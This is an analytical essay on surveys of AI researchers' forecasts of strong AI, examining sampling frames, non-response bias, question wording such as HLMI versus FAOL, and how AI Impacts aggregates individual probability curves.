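Hinton's statements since 2023 make him a safe example of a researcher who thinks strong AI is more likely than not within fifty years. Schmidhuber is a less certain example, and George and Agüera y Arcas have not said enough to count as examples. The table counts the fifty years from the date of each statement.

| Speaker and date | Event | Horizon | Strength of claim | Reading of "may" it supports |
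|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2015 | "A.I.", undefined | 2070 or later | Flat, but said in casual conversation | None; taken literally, it rejects all three |
| Hinton, 2018 | Two-hour Turing test | 10 to 100 years | "Reasonable amount of probability" | Live possibility |
| Hinton, 2020 | Deep learning replicates all of human intelligence | None given | Firm belief, if conceptual breakthroughs come | None by itself |
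| Hinton, 2023 | AI smarter than people | 5 to 20 years | A range with no stated probability | More likely than not |
| Schmidhuber, 2016 | Machines better than humans at general problem solving | "Not so many decades" | "May" | Live possibility |
| Schmidhuber, 2016 | Trillions of robot factories on the asteroid belt | 2050 | "Will", in a conference talk | More likely than not, if he meant it as a forecast |
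| Schmidhuber, 2017 | Cheap hardware on the scale of the brain | "Soon"; 2041 for a network the size of a cortex | Confident, if the price trend continues | None by itself |
| George, at DeepMind | Strong AI, by a route other than language models | None given | Treats it as possible | None by itself |
| Agüera y Arcas, 2023 to 2026 | General intelligence in current language models | Already here | Confident | All three on his own definition; no dated claim about strong AI |

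## Whom to count as a machine-learning researcher

To find out whether the field takes strong AI seriously, someone has to decide which people make up the field and then ask a fair sample of them. Quoting famous researchers can't settle the question, because one side can quote Hinton and the other can quote somebody equally famous.

### Rival lists

In 2015 the writer Ramez Naam asked on the blog Marginal Revolution what AI researchers thought about the dangers of AI. He noted that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, who had all expressed concern, were not AI researchers. The AI researchers he quoted, including Andrew Ng of the Chinese search company Baidu and Yann LeCun, head of Facebook's AI lab, were much calmer.

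Scott Alexander thought Naam had cherry-picked his researchers and replied with his own list, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on Slate Star Codex. To qualify, a person had to be a full professor with many highly cited papers or a respected scientist at a big company. They also had to have made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligent AI, or about a near-term "singularity", the point at which machines outthink people and begin to improve themselves. Ten living researchers qualified, including Schmidhuber, Sutton, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Alexander added two dead ones, Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

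Alexander was answering a question about danger, so his list is only partly useful for a question about dates. Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, and the roboticist Hans Moravec expected it by 2040. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision, took seriously the idea that superhuman AI might come in 20 or 30 years, and admitted that he was taking a risk by saying so. But the statements Alexander quotes from Russell give no date. Alexander thought that sceptics and believers disagreed about when to start preparing, not about when human-level AI would arrive. As evidence, he mentioned that Bostrom and Muehlhauser, who both worried about AI, expected human-level AI significantly later than the researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey did.

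David McAllester, a professor in Chicago who is on the list, wrote that most computer science academics "dismiss any talk of real success" in AI, which suggests that views like his are in the minority. He disagreed with them, arguing that nobody can predict when human-level AI will come. His remark is one man's impression of his colleagues, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how few of them agreed with him.

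Neither list shows how many researchers its names were drawn from. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, granted that a good collection of quotations can show that worry about AI is no longer a fringe view. She still found it hard to see how opinion was distributed without knowing how many names there are in total, how prominent they are, and which opinions tend to get published. Even a tiny minority could supply enough names for either list. AI Impacts can now contact around 20,000 authors from the six publication venues it draws on. If only 1% of them expected strong AI within fifty years, those 200 people could fill Alexander's list twenty times over, and if 99% expected it, the remaining 200 could fill Naam's.

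A commenter on Alexander's post raised a different objection, that the people who become AI researchers may be those who are already hopeful about AI. He wrote that surprisingly many astrophysicists believe that Mars has or had microbes, perhaps for the same reason. Alexander answered that people who dismiss AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant will have nobody left to trust. Another commenter replied that both groups might really be untrustworthy, for different reasons.

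The Mars argument bears on whether researchers are right, not on whether their view is mainstream. If optimists choose to go into machine learning, the field really is optimistic, and an accurate survey should find that. Self-selection would be a problem here only if the optimists within the field were also the ones who answered surveys.

### Martin Ford's eighteen guesses

Asking everyone on a list the same question is better than collecting quotations. In 2018, Ford asked his 23 interviewees for their median dates, and eighteen gave one. In *When Will Science Achieve AI*, Ford reports an average of 2099, with answers ranging from Kurzweil's 2029 to Brooks's 2200.

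That average is weak evidence against strong AI within fifty years because a mean is a poor summary of dates like these. Guesses can't be earlier than the present but can be arbitrarily late, so late guesses can pull the mean further than early ones. Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, admits that he may have skewed the average a little and wishes he had said 2300 instead of 2200. With 18 guesses, the extra hundred years would have moved the mean by between five and six years, to about 2105. Without Brooks it would have been 2093. If he had said 3000, it would have been 2143, with the other 17 guesses unchanged. An answer of "never" can't be included in a mean.

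Ford's book lists all 18 guesses, most of them without names. The four earliest are 2029, 2036, 2038 and 2040. Three people said 2068, and the other eleven gave years from 2080 to 2200. The two middle guesses are 2088 and 2098, so the median is about 2093. It would be the same if Brooks had named a later year.

For the fifty-year question, a count is more useful than either average. Four of the 18 thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2068, fifty years after the interviews, and three put the chance at exactly even by that year, presumably because fifty years is a round number. So seven people, or 39%, gave it at least an even chance. Among these 18, the view that it will probably happen within fifty years was a minority opinion, but not a fringe one. Their answers don't show how many of the other eleven gave it a 10% chance, though someone with a median date of 2098 could easily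 do so.

Eighteen people chosen by a journalist still can't represent the field. Ford wanted interesting interviews, and his 23 interviewees included the philosopher Bostrom and Bryan Johnson, founder of the neurotechnology company Kernel. Most of the others were well-known leaders of laboratories or companies, whose opinions could differ from those of the thousands of people who write most of the papers.

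### Choosing where to look

A survey draws its respondents from a list of people called a sampling frame. Müller and Bostrom used four in 2012 and 2013, and their results show how much the choice matters. They invited participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. They asked all four groups to estimate when HLMI, in the milder of its two senses, would arrive.

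| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| 100 most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All four | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

People who attend a conference on AGI usually take AGI seriously. They made up 20% of those Müller and Bostrom invited to their survey but 42% of those who answered, because they had by far the highest response rate. Together with the philosophy conference attendees, they supplied two-thirds of the answers. Slate Star Codex Abridged (2017), a collection of Alexander's posts, criticizes the survey for oversampling "weird futurist conferences", and the table supports this criticism.

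The median of a combined group always lies between the lowest and highest medians of its parts. By the table's figures, if Müller and Bostrom had left out the AGI conferences, their overall median date would have fallen between 2048 and 2050, up to ten years later than the one they reported. Including the enthusiasts therefore made strong AI look closer, but the median would have been well within fifty years of 2013 either way.

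Surveys taken at conferences on human-level AI can produce much more extreme results. Brooks mentions one from 2018 in which 37% of respondents expected human-level AI within five to ten years. He was unimpressed by the conference but conceded that most of the people there had paid jobs in companies or universities. Still, they had gone to hear about human-level AI, so it would be misleading to quote the 37% as the opinion of "AI researchers" in general.

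Choosing only eminent people doesn't reliably solve the problem. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a median date of 2050, while the people Ford interviewed about five years later gave a median of roughly 2093. Ford asked about a more capable machine, which explains some of the gap. The groups were also small, with 29 and 18 people, so a few different replies could have moved either median a long way.

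In 2017 Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, put the same questions to 200 authors from leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 non-experts who had read an online article about AI. The median date for HLMI, again in the milder sense, was 2061 among the AI authors, 2065 among the roboticists and 2039 among the non-experts. The non-experts had chosen to read about AI and answer a survey about it, so they don't represent the public. But the comparison shows that a poll open to anyone interested in AI can give a date more than twenty years earlier than the researchers' own, which is a good reason to check who answered before believing a headline about "experts".

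### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts identifies machine-learning researchers by their papers at leading machine-learning conferences. This test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about strong AI, and the survey's organisers don't decide who passes it. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran the first round with three collaborators. They invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and Alexander thought the result was a pretty good cross-section of mainstream opinion in the field.

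The 2022 round used the same two conferences. In October 2023, the organisers added a third machine-learning conference (ICLR), two conferences on AI in general (AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of the earlier rounds. The fourth round, in December 2024, went to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

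| Round | Whom AI Impacts invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 authors, two venues | 352 | 22% |
| 2022 | Authors at two venues | 738 | About 17% |
| 2023 | Around 20,000 authors, six venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 19,874 email addresses, six venues | 2,052, of whom 1,580 entered the analysis | 10% |

The Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) explains the gap in the last row. The organisers found they had invited some people by mistake and removed 472 of the replies, or 23%. It isn't clear how many of the people who didn't reply were also invited by mistake. If such mistakes were as common among them as among those who replied, the response rate for real authors was still about 10%, but if nearly all of them were real authors, it was closer to 8%.

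AI Impacts advertises the December 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right if size means the number of respondents, because its own 2023 round had 2,778. The smaller size hardly affects accuracy. With 1,580 randomly chosen respondents, the chance error on a share near 50% is about 2.5 percentage points either way, and somewhat more in practice because the organisers randomly give each person only some of the questions. But this calculation assumes that the people who answered are like those who didn't, and surveying more people wouldn't make that true.

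The wider frame also adds conferences on general AI, which bring in people who work on logic or planning, for example, and may not think of themselves as machine-learning researchers. Each author's answer counts equally, whether the author is a doctoral student with one paper or the head of a laboratory with two hundred. That is the right rule for finding out what researchers in a field believe, although someone who wanted the most informed forecast might prefer to give the laboratory head more weight.

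### What the silent majority could believe

Non-response bias is the error that occurs when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. In the December 2024 round, nine out of ten people invited didn't answer. How much this biased the results depends on how much their opinions differ from those of the people who did.

Suppose that 70% of respondents hold some view, such as that strong AI is more likely than not within fifty years. (The 70% is invented.) The share of the whole field that holds it is

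F = r × a + (1 − r) × s

where r is the response rate, a is the share among those who answered, and s is the share among those who didn't. With a response rate of 10.3%, the people who answered and hold the view make up 0.103 × 0.70, or 7.2%, of everyone invited. To reach half of the field, another 42.8% must come from the silent, who are 89.7% of the total. Dividing 42.8 by 89.7 gives 47.7%. The view therefore remains a majority opinion unless fewer than about 48% of the silent hold it.

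If we know nothing about the nonrespondents' views, the share of the field that holds this view could be anywhere from 7%, if none of them hold it, to 97%, if all of them do. Even if every respondent held it, it could still be a minority view in the field. But for the view to lose its majority, support among nonrespondents would have to be 22 percentage points lower than among respondents, and something would have to cause such a large difference.

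This is easier to judge by comparing how likely each side would have to be to answer. Suppose 1,000 researchers are evenly split and 103 answer, 72 who hold the view and 31 who don't. Then about 14% of the 500 believers answered, but only about 6% of the 500 doubters, so believers would have to be about 2.3 times as likely to answer. That ratio, 70 divided by 30, is the same at any response rate because it depends only on the split among the respondents.

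The ratio depends heavily on the split. If 90% of respondents held the view, believers would have to be nine times as likely as others to respond before the view lost its majority in the field. If 55% held it, they would need to be only 1.2 times as likely, and a difference in enthusiasm that small would not be surprising. So a large majority can withstand a lot of non-response bias, but a narrow one in any of these surveys is not reliable evidence of a majority in the field.

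Müller and Bostrom's survey shows that response rates can differ greatly between groups. The rate at the AGI conferences was more than twice that of the most-cited authors and more than six times that of the Greek association. The researchers contacted each group separately, and the AGI participants could easily see that the survey was about their favourite subject. AI Impacts designed its invitations to avoid this.

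### Checking for bias

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace defends the methods, arguing that 15% is a normal response rate for this kind of survey. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% but predicted only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Another recent survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had 53% more respondents than the 2023 round but a response rate of only 4%. Grace also faults that survey for apparently excluding a fifth of its completed questionnaires. Her own team excluded 23% in the next round, and she might have dropped the criticism after that.

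The organisers wrote to every author they could find, described the subject vaguely as "the future of AI progress", sent many reminders and offered money, about $50 each in 2023. The payment gives people a reason to answer whatever their opinions, so even researchers who find talk of strong AI silly may respond.

Some people could have opened the questionnaire and left because they disliked the questions. Grace reports that about 15% of those who looked at the questions in 2023 answered none of them. Among those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end, and on average only 4% of the people who saw a question skipped it. So if many sceptics stayed away, most of them must have done so after seeing only the invitation.

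The invited researchers might have recognised the organisers, who have links to the community of people concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including some from well-known organisations in that community, and couldn't distinguish the differences in response rates from chance. She admits that this wasn't a careful experiment, since she was also changing other parts of the invitation to get more replies.

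For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues also looked up available details of many people who hadn't answered. They found that most groups responded at similar rates. The notable exceptions were women, who answered at about 66% of the overall rate, and people who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia, who answered at about 84%.

Neither gap could change a result like 70% by much. Women were about a tenth of the researchers invited, so at that rate they made up 6.6% of the respondents instead of 10%. Even if women and men differed by 20 percentage points on some question, correcting the imbalance would change the total by less than one point. The second gap made the survey's dates slightly later, whereas critics usually suspect a bias toward early dates. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI earlier than the others did, so more answers from them would have made the dates earlier.

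These comparisons can't rule out the most worrying bias, though, which is that researchers who find strong AI exciting may be more likely to answer. Two people of the same age and gender, with the same degree, place of study and kind of job, can disagree completely about strong AI. Sarma and colleagues list this bias among the limitations of expert surveys, warning that selection may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

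Grace's best answer comes from a survey question about how much respondents had previously thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. About a tenth chose the top option, "a great deal", and she treats this as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to the AI safety community. Even if all of them expected strong AI within fifty years and none should have been surveyed, which is a generous allowance for the bias, removing them would only lower a hypothetical majority of 70% to 67%.

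However, a researcher might expect strong AI in fifteen years and be eager to say so without ever having thought much about what it would do to society. Grace also compared people who had thought little about the subject with everyone else, and found that both groups gave the same median chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, 5%. This is good evidence about the risk figure, which critics attacked most visibly in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, after newspapers had put the 5% in their headlines. It is weaker evidence about dates, since the same person can expect strong AI soon and think it will be perfectly safe.

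Bias can also occur in the opposite direction if people who fear AI refuse to help with research that they think will speed it up or distract from other problems. In the 2024 round, the organisers asked people who declined to take part to say why. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned such concerns. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to estimate anything, but the two answers suggest that not everyone who declines is a sceptic about strong AI.

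Grace mentions a better test that her team hasn't run, paying some people much more than $50. If the organisers offered, say, $500 to a few hundred authors chosen at random, far more of them would probably answer. If their predicted dates matched everyone else's, there would be little reason to worry about people who don't respond to the ordinary survey. If their dates were much later, the difference would show roughly how far the ordinary survey was off.

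Until someone does this, comparisons between rounds are somewhat safer than the figures from any one round. If every round overrepresents enthusiasts slightly and by about the same amount, comparing rounds mostly cancels out the bias. But the response rate has more than halved since 2016, and the sampling frame has grown from two venues to six, so part of any change could come from a change in who answers.

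### Researchers who don't publish

A sampling frame built from published papers misses researchers who don't publish. This used to be a small problem, because industrial laboratories sent much of their best work to the same conferences as universities. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the December 2024 round think that researchers at the frontier companies, which build the most capable models, are probably under-represented because these companies have published less and less at the six venues in recent years.

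It would be odd to leave people who work at AI companies out of a count of machine-learning researchers, since they do much of the most important work in the field and see systems that outsiders don't. They may also have a stake in believing that their own products will lead to strong AI, which is a reason to doubt their forecasts but not to exclude them from the count.

Counting researchers at frontier laboratories in full would probably make strong AI look closer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier laboratories and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical that AI would improve itself explosively once it could do AI research. This is indirect evidence, because a person can expect strong AI by 2040 without expecting an explosion,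 and 25 interviews are too few to establish how large the difference is. But it agrees with a finding from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts, whose median member, according to Portfolio, expects much less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies do.

The number of frontier staff limits how much including them can change the overall share. If they were a tenth of the field, the survey had missed all of them, and every one expected strong AI within fifty years, then including them would raise a share of 70% among the others to 73% for the whole field. It would raise a share of 45% to 50.5%, turning a minority into a bare majority.

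## How the wording of the question changes the answer

In October 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,714 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their aggregate forecast, the average of all their probability curves, reached 50% in 2047. Another 774 researchers from the same pool were asked about occupations instead of tasks, and their aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2116. Nearly all of the 69-year gap must come from the questions, because AI Impacts assigned them at random and differences between the two groups of researchers can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

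### Tasks or occupations

The same gap between HLMI (all tasks) and FAOL (all occupations) has appeared in every round of the survey, and it is the largest wording effect anyone has found on this subject. The table shows the dates by which the aggregate forecast reached 50%.

| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years | Years from survey to FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 122 |
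| 2022 | About 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 74 |

The FAOL dates for 2016 and 2022 are based on only 97 and 202 answers, so some of the change between those rounds may be chance. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is far too large and consistent to be chance. Grace and colleagues also found it in 2016 among researchers from different parts of the world. Those who had studied in Asia put HLMI 30 years away and FAOL 104, while those who had studied in North America put them 74 and 169 years away.

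In all four rounds, the HLMI date was less than fifty years away and the FAOL date was more than fifty years away. A person can therefore cite the survey accurately for either side, quoting 2042 to show that researchers expect human-level machines within fifty years or 2098 to show that they don't. In practice, nearly everyone quotes the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at twenty works that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave at least one of these results. Six reported only HLMI, and one reported both.

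The choice of question matters much less if "may" only means a live possibility, taken here as a chance of at least 10%. The aggregate forecast gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2036 in the 2016 round, by 2050 in the 2022 round and by 2037 in the 2023 round, all well inside fifty years. Adamczewski's tabulation of the individual 2023 answers shows a similar result. Among respondents asked how likely FAOL was within fifty years, the median answer was 10%, so at least half gave it that chance or more. At least 15% of them put the chance at 60% or higher. Even with the wording least favourable to strong AI, then, many researchers think it may happen within fifty years, and a minority too large to call fringe think it probably will.

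### Why the dates differ

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the wording alone changed the answers. Scott Alexander interpreted it that way on Slate Star Codex in 2017 and concluded that it was hard to argue that AI experts had a strong opinion about the date. But the two questions differ in more than the words "task" and "occupation", and the survey's data allow a rough test of several explanations.

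Only the people who got the HLMI question had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The FAOL group was free to imagine wars, pandemics or bans on research, which would push their dates back. For this to explain the gap, though, they would have to be extraordinarily gloomy. On average, respondents in 2023 gave HLMI an 18.3% chance within ten years, and gave FAOL a 6.0% chance. If the two groups had the same beliefs about the technology and differed only in whether they allowed for disruption, then the chance of ten years without a major disruption could be at most

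6.0 / 18.3 = 33%

Researchers would have to think there was about a 67% chance that something would seriously disrupt science by 2033. The figures for twenty years, 34.7% and 12.3%, imply almost the same probability. Some researchers may be that worried, but it is hard to believe the average one is.

Respondents may also have taken "full automation of labour" (FAOL) to mean that machines had actually replaced the workers, although the question tells them to think about feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues made this mistake even with the published survey in front of them, writing that the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". A researcher hurrying through the questionnaire could easily do the same.

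The dates for single occupations suggest that most respondents, at least at first, were judging when machines could do a job rather than when they would replace the workers. In 2016 respondents expected truck driving to be automatable by 2027 and retail sales by 2031, and few people would have expected every truck driver to be replaced within eleven years. Still, someone might follow the instruction for truck drivers and forget it when the question turns to the whole economy. Adamczewski found that the fitted curves for full automation of labor (FAOL) fall into two clusters in 2080 and 2100, one near zero and one near certainty, while the curves for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) never split so sharply. The split could mean that people read the FAOL question in two different ways, but it could also mean that they understood it correctly and disagreed about the answer.

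The survey answers don't give much support to another suggestion from Grace and colleagues, that "occupation" may make people think of physical work while "task" doesn't. If so, researchers might be forecasting software when asked about tasks and robots when asked about occupations. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to name an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Their most common choices were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). Apart from some of the healthcare jobs, none of these involves especially demanding manual work. And in 2016 the forecast for surgeons, whose work requires unusual manual dexterity, was 2053, eight years before the forecast for *every* task.

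The most plausible explanation is that the FAOL group had just been thinking about hard cases. Its members first had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be automated last. The HLMI group did not answer these questions first. "Every task" includes the hardest tasks, but people can easily read the phrase without thinking of them.

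The forecasts for AI research fit this explanation. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Europe, Asia and North America all put the automation of their own job at least 80 years away. Yet the aggregate forecast for every task, which would include the tasks in AI research, was 45 years. Researchers therefore gave late dates for a single difficult job they knew well, even without being asked about all human labour. Alexander suggested that they had only a vague idea of what writing a bestseller involves, but knew from daily experience how many parts of AI research a machine would have to master.

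He was also puzzled that full automation came some forty years later still, and asked what other job could take so much longer. Part of the answer may be that nobody knows which job will be last. If two jobs each have an independent 50% chance of being automatable by 2100, there is only a 25% chance that both will be. The more jobs there are, the later the date by which *all* of them are probably automatable. But the same reasoning applies to tasks, and the HLMI group doesn't seem to have used it.

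The FAOL group is asked about four occupations first, so its answers may reflect more thought, which is some reason to take them more seriously than people usually do. But asking respondents to name the job that is hardest to automate could make full automation look harder than it is. AI Impacts could measure the effect of these questions by asking some of the HLMI group about the same four occupations first. According to Portfolio, the organisers still couldn't explain the size of the gap between the two groups' answers in the most recent round, and suggested only that differences in definition and format might contribute.

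Adamczewski treats the two questions as equally good attempts at the same thing and pools the answers with equal weight. He also uses the median of the curves instead of their average. For 2023, his combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is exactly fifty years after the survey, so pooling doesn't settle the dispute. It also isn't clear that pooling is right. If many people in the FAOL group were forecasting adoption, the combined figure includes their mistake. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that combining the questions is an improvement.

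FAOL, like HLMI, is a stricter standard than strong AI, so a researcher who expects FAOL in 2116 may well expect strong AI decades earlier. The late FAOL dates show that the HLMI date is much less firm than it looks when a newspaper prints it alone, but they don't show that researchers reject strong AI within fifty years.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The wording also matters when the event stays the same. An interviewer can name some years and ask Mara how likely strong AI is by each of them, which is the fixed-years form. On the curve given earlier, she would answer 11% for 10 years, 31% for 20 and 65% for 40. The interviewer can also name some probabilities and ask when the chance will reach each of them, which is the fixed-probabilities form. Mara would then answer 10 years for 10%, 30 for 50% and 70 for 90%. All six answers are points on one curve, so the choice of form shouldn't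 matter.

Respondents give different forecasts depending on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, half were asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach a given probability, and half were asked how likely it was within a given number of years. The aggregate forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years with fixed probabilities and after 34 years with fixed years. The wording also affected forecasts about retail salespeople. Adamczewski found that the typical person in the fixed-years group gave automation of that job a 50% chance by 2043, while only about 15% of the fixed-probabilities group put their own 50% date in 2043 or later.

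Nobody knows which form of the question gives better forecasts. The organisers of the 2016 survey found no clear guidance in the research on forecasting, so they averaged the two, and later rounds have done the same. The aggregate forecast combines each person's fitted curve, with equal weight for each form. The 2047 date for HLMI therefore combines the answers of two groups whose own dates were about 2040 and 2057.

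In 2023, the form of the question didn't affect whether the 50% date for HLMI fell within fifty years, since the two forms gave 17 and 34 years. In 2016 it might have. A regression on the 2016 responses implies that people asked about fixed probabilities gave median dates about 29% nearer than people asked about fixed years, after allowing for region, seniority and other factors. With a combined date of 45 years, that difference would put the two groups at very roughly 38 and 53 years. The estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that a survey using only one form could have put the date either within fifty years or beyond it, depending on the form.

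Older surveys used only one form of the question. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked respondents by what year high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach given probabilities, and reported a one in two chance by 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. The survey's milder definition of HLMI, its choice of conferences and the form of its question all made early dates more likely.

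Most of the fixed-years questions in the AI Impacts surveys are about 10, 20 and 50 years, but the HLMI question is about 10, 20 and 40. The 40 began as a mistake, and the organisers kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable. As a result, respondents have given a direct probability for FAOL within fifty years but not for HLMI, and analysts have to read the HLMI figure off the fitted curves.

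### Etzioni's poll

A poll that offers a few date ranges to choose from gives much less information than either form. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote to 193 Fellows (distinguished members) of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought we would achieve it. Eighty replied.

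| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, which let him put 92.5% of the Fellows' answers in that category. MIT Technology Review published his article under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

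In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected first that Etzioni, whose only question was about timing, hadn't asked about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked about the effects on humanity, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who responded saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or catastrophic outcome.

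Dafoe and Russell also thought that the two polls agreed about dates. More than half of Bostrom's respondents thought even a 50% chance of *human-level* intelligence was more than 25 years away, so it was no surprise that two-thirds of Etzioni's thought the same of superintelligence. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, and Bostrom had written that the survey dates left too little probability for late arrival. By Etzioni's reasoning, neither man considered superintelligence a threat, though both were well known for warning about it. Dafoe and Russell added that the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

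In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He defended the poll as unique data and said that disagreement remained on many of the details, which he did not discuss.

Dafoe and Russell are right about the dates, and their argument is even stronger when applied to strong AI within fifty years. A Fellow who was certain that superintelligence would arrive in 2045 had to choose "more than 25 years", the same answer as one who expected it in the next millennium. The poll also didn't let respondents give probabilities. If Mara had faced these options for strong AI, she would have picked "more than 25 years" because her median date is 30 years away, even though she sees a 41% chance of it arriving within 25 years.

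Even the Fellows who answered "never" were talking about superintelligence. Most of them probably doubted strong AI as well, but a person can think that machines will one day match us and never greatly surpass us. Since superintelligence would include strong AI, the poll shows that at least 7.5% of those who answered expected strong AI within 25 years. The other 92.5% could have held any view about whether it may arrive within fifty years. The results are therefore consistent with the fifty-year view but don't do much to support it.

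### Questions about the route

In March 2025 the AAAI published the report of its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research, which included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Asked whether scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI, 76% said it was unlikely or very unlikely. The question covered only current approaches, so someone who gave that answer could still expect AGI to arrive by another route.

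The question was about whether scaling would succeed and had no date in it, so the answers don't show when respondents expect strong AI. Dileep George, for example, could call success by scaling "very unlikely" and still expect strong AI in ten years, because he expects a different method to work.

To get from the route to the date, we need to know how likely the person thinks the other routes are:

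P(AGI within 50 years) = P(scaling works in time) + P(it doesn't) × P(something else does, given that)

Two researchers who both give scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI would both have answered "unlikely" to the AAAI's question, but they could still disagree about whether AGI will probably come within fifty years. If one thinks another approach has a 50% chance of succeeding in that time if scaling fails, she should put AGI within fifty years at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the other gives the other approaches only a 10% chance, his total is 28%.

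People who doubt that scaling will be enough probably expect strong AI later, on average, than people who trust scaling, because they have ruled out one quick route to it. But researchers don't generally think that progress comes from scale alone. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents considered how AI progress over the past decade would have differed with half as much of each of five inputs, including funding, training data and better algorithms. They thought cheaper computing had mattered most, but that all five had contributed substantially. For researchers who think this way, "scaling won't be enough" means that the field will need new ideas, as it usually has.

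### Reading a poll question

Before using a poll as evidence about strong AI within fifty years, a reader can check the following points.

- What has to arrive? Superintelligence and FAOL are harder to achieve than strong AI, so late dates for them say little against it. Some definitions of AGI are easier, and early dates for those say little in its favour.
- Does the event happen when a machine could do the work, or when firms actually use it? If the wording is vague, respondents will have split on this.
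- Could respondents give probabilities? If they had to pick a range, look at where the last dated option ends. When everything after 25 years is in one box, nobody can recover an opinion about fifty.
- If they gave probabilities, did the organisers fix the years or the probabilities? The second form tends to give earlier dates, so a comparison between polls that used different forms is unsafe.
- What did respondents have to assume, and what had they just been answering? A list of difficult jobs beforehand may be worth decades.
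- Is the question about a date at all? People often report answers about danger or about the merits of language models as if they were forecasts.
- Does the headline use the same words as the question? If it doesn't, go by the question.

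## From individual answers to a verdict on the field

When a newspaper reports that AI researchers expect human-level machines by 2047, that year has been calculated from 1,714 people's answers. It isn't a year that a typical researcher named or that half of the researchers voted for, and it doesn't show how many of them think strong AI will probably arrive within fifty years.

### How AI Impacts builds the average curve

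Each respondent gives three points, each pairing a number of years with a probability. The organisers then clean up the answers. If someone typed "2033" where the form asked for a number of years, Grace and colleagues subtracted 2023 to get 10. They also removed answers in which the probability fell as time passed, because the chance that something has already happened can't go down. In the 2023 round, this removed 555 of the 17,793 answers to all the questions about dates.

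People who wrote "never" stayed in the sample. The organisers replaced the word with 100,000,000 years. A respondent who wrote "never" for all three probabilities therefore has a curve that stays at practically zero over any period likely to matter.

The next step is to fit a gamma curve to each person's three points. The general formula is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

Here t is the number of years after the survey, k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. Mara's curve has k = 2 and θ = 17.9, which reduces the integral to the simpler formula given earlier. In the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues chose k and θ for each person by least squares, meaning they picked the pair that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers.

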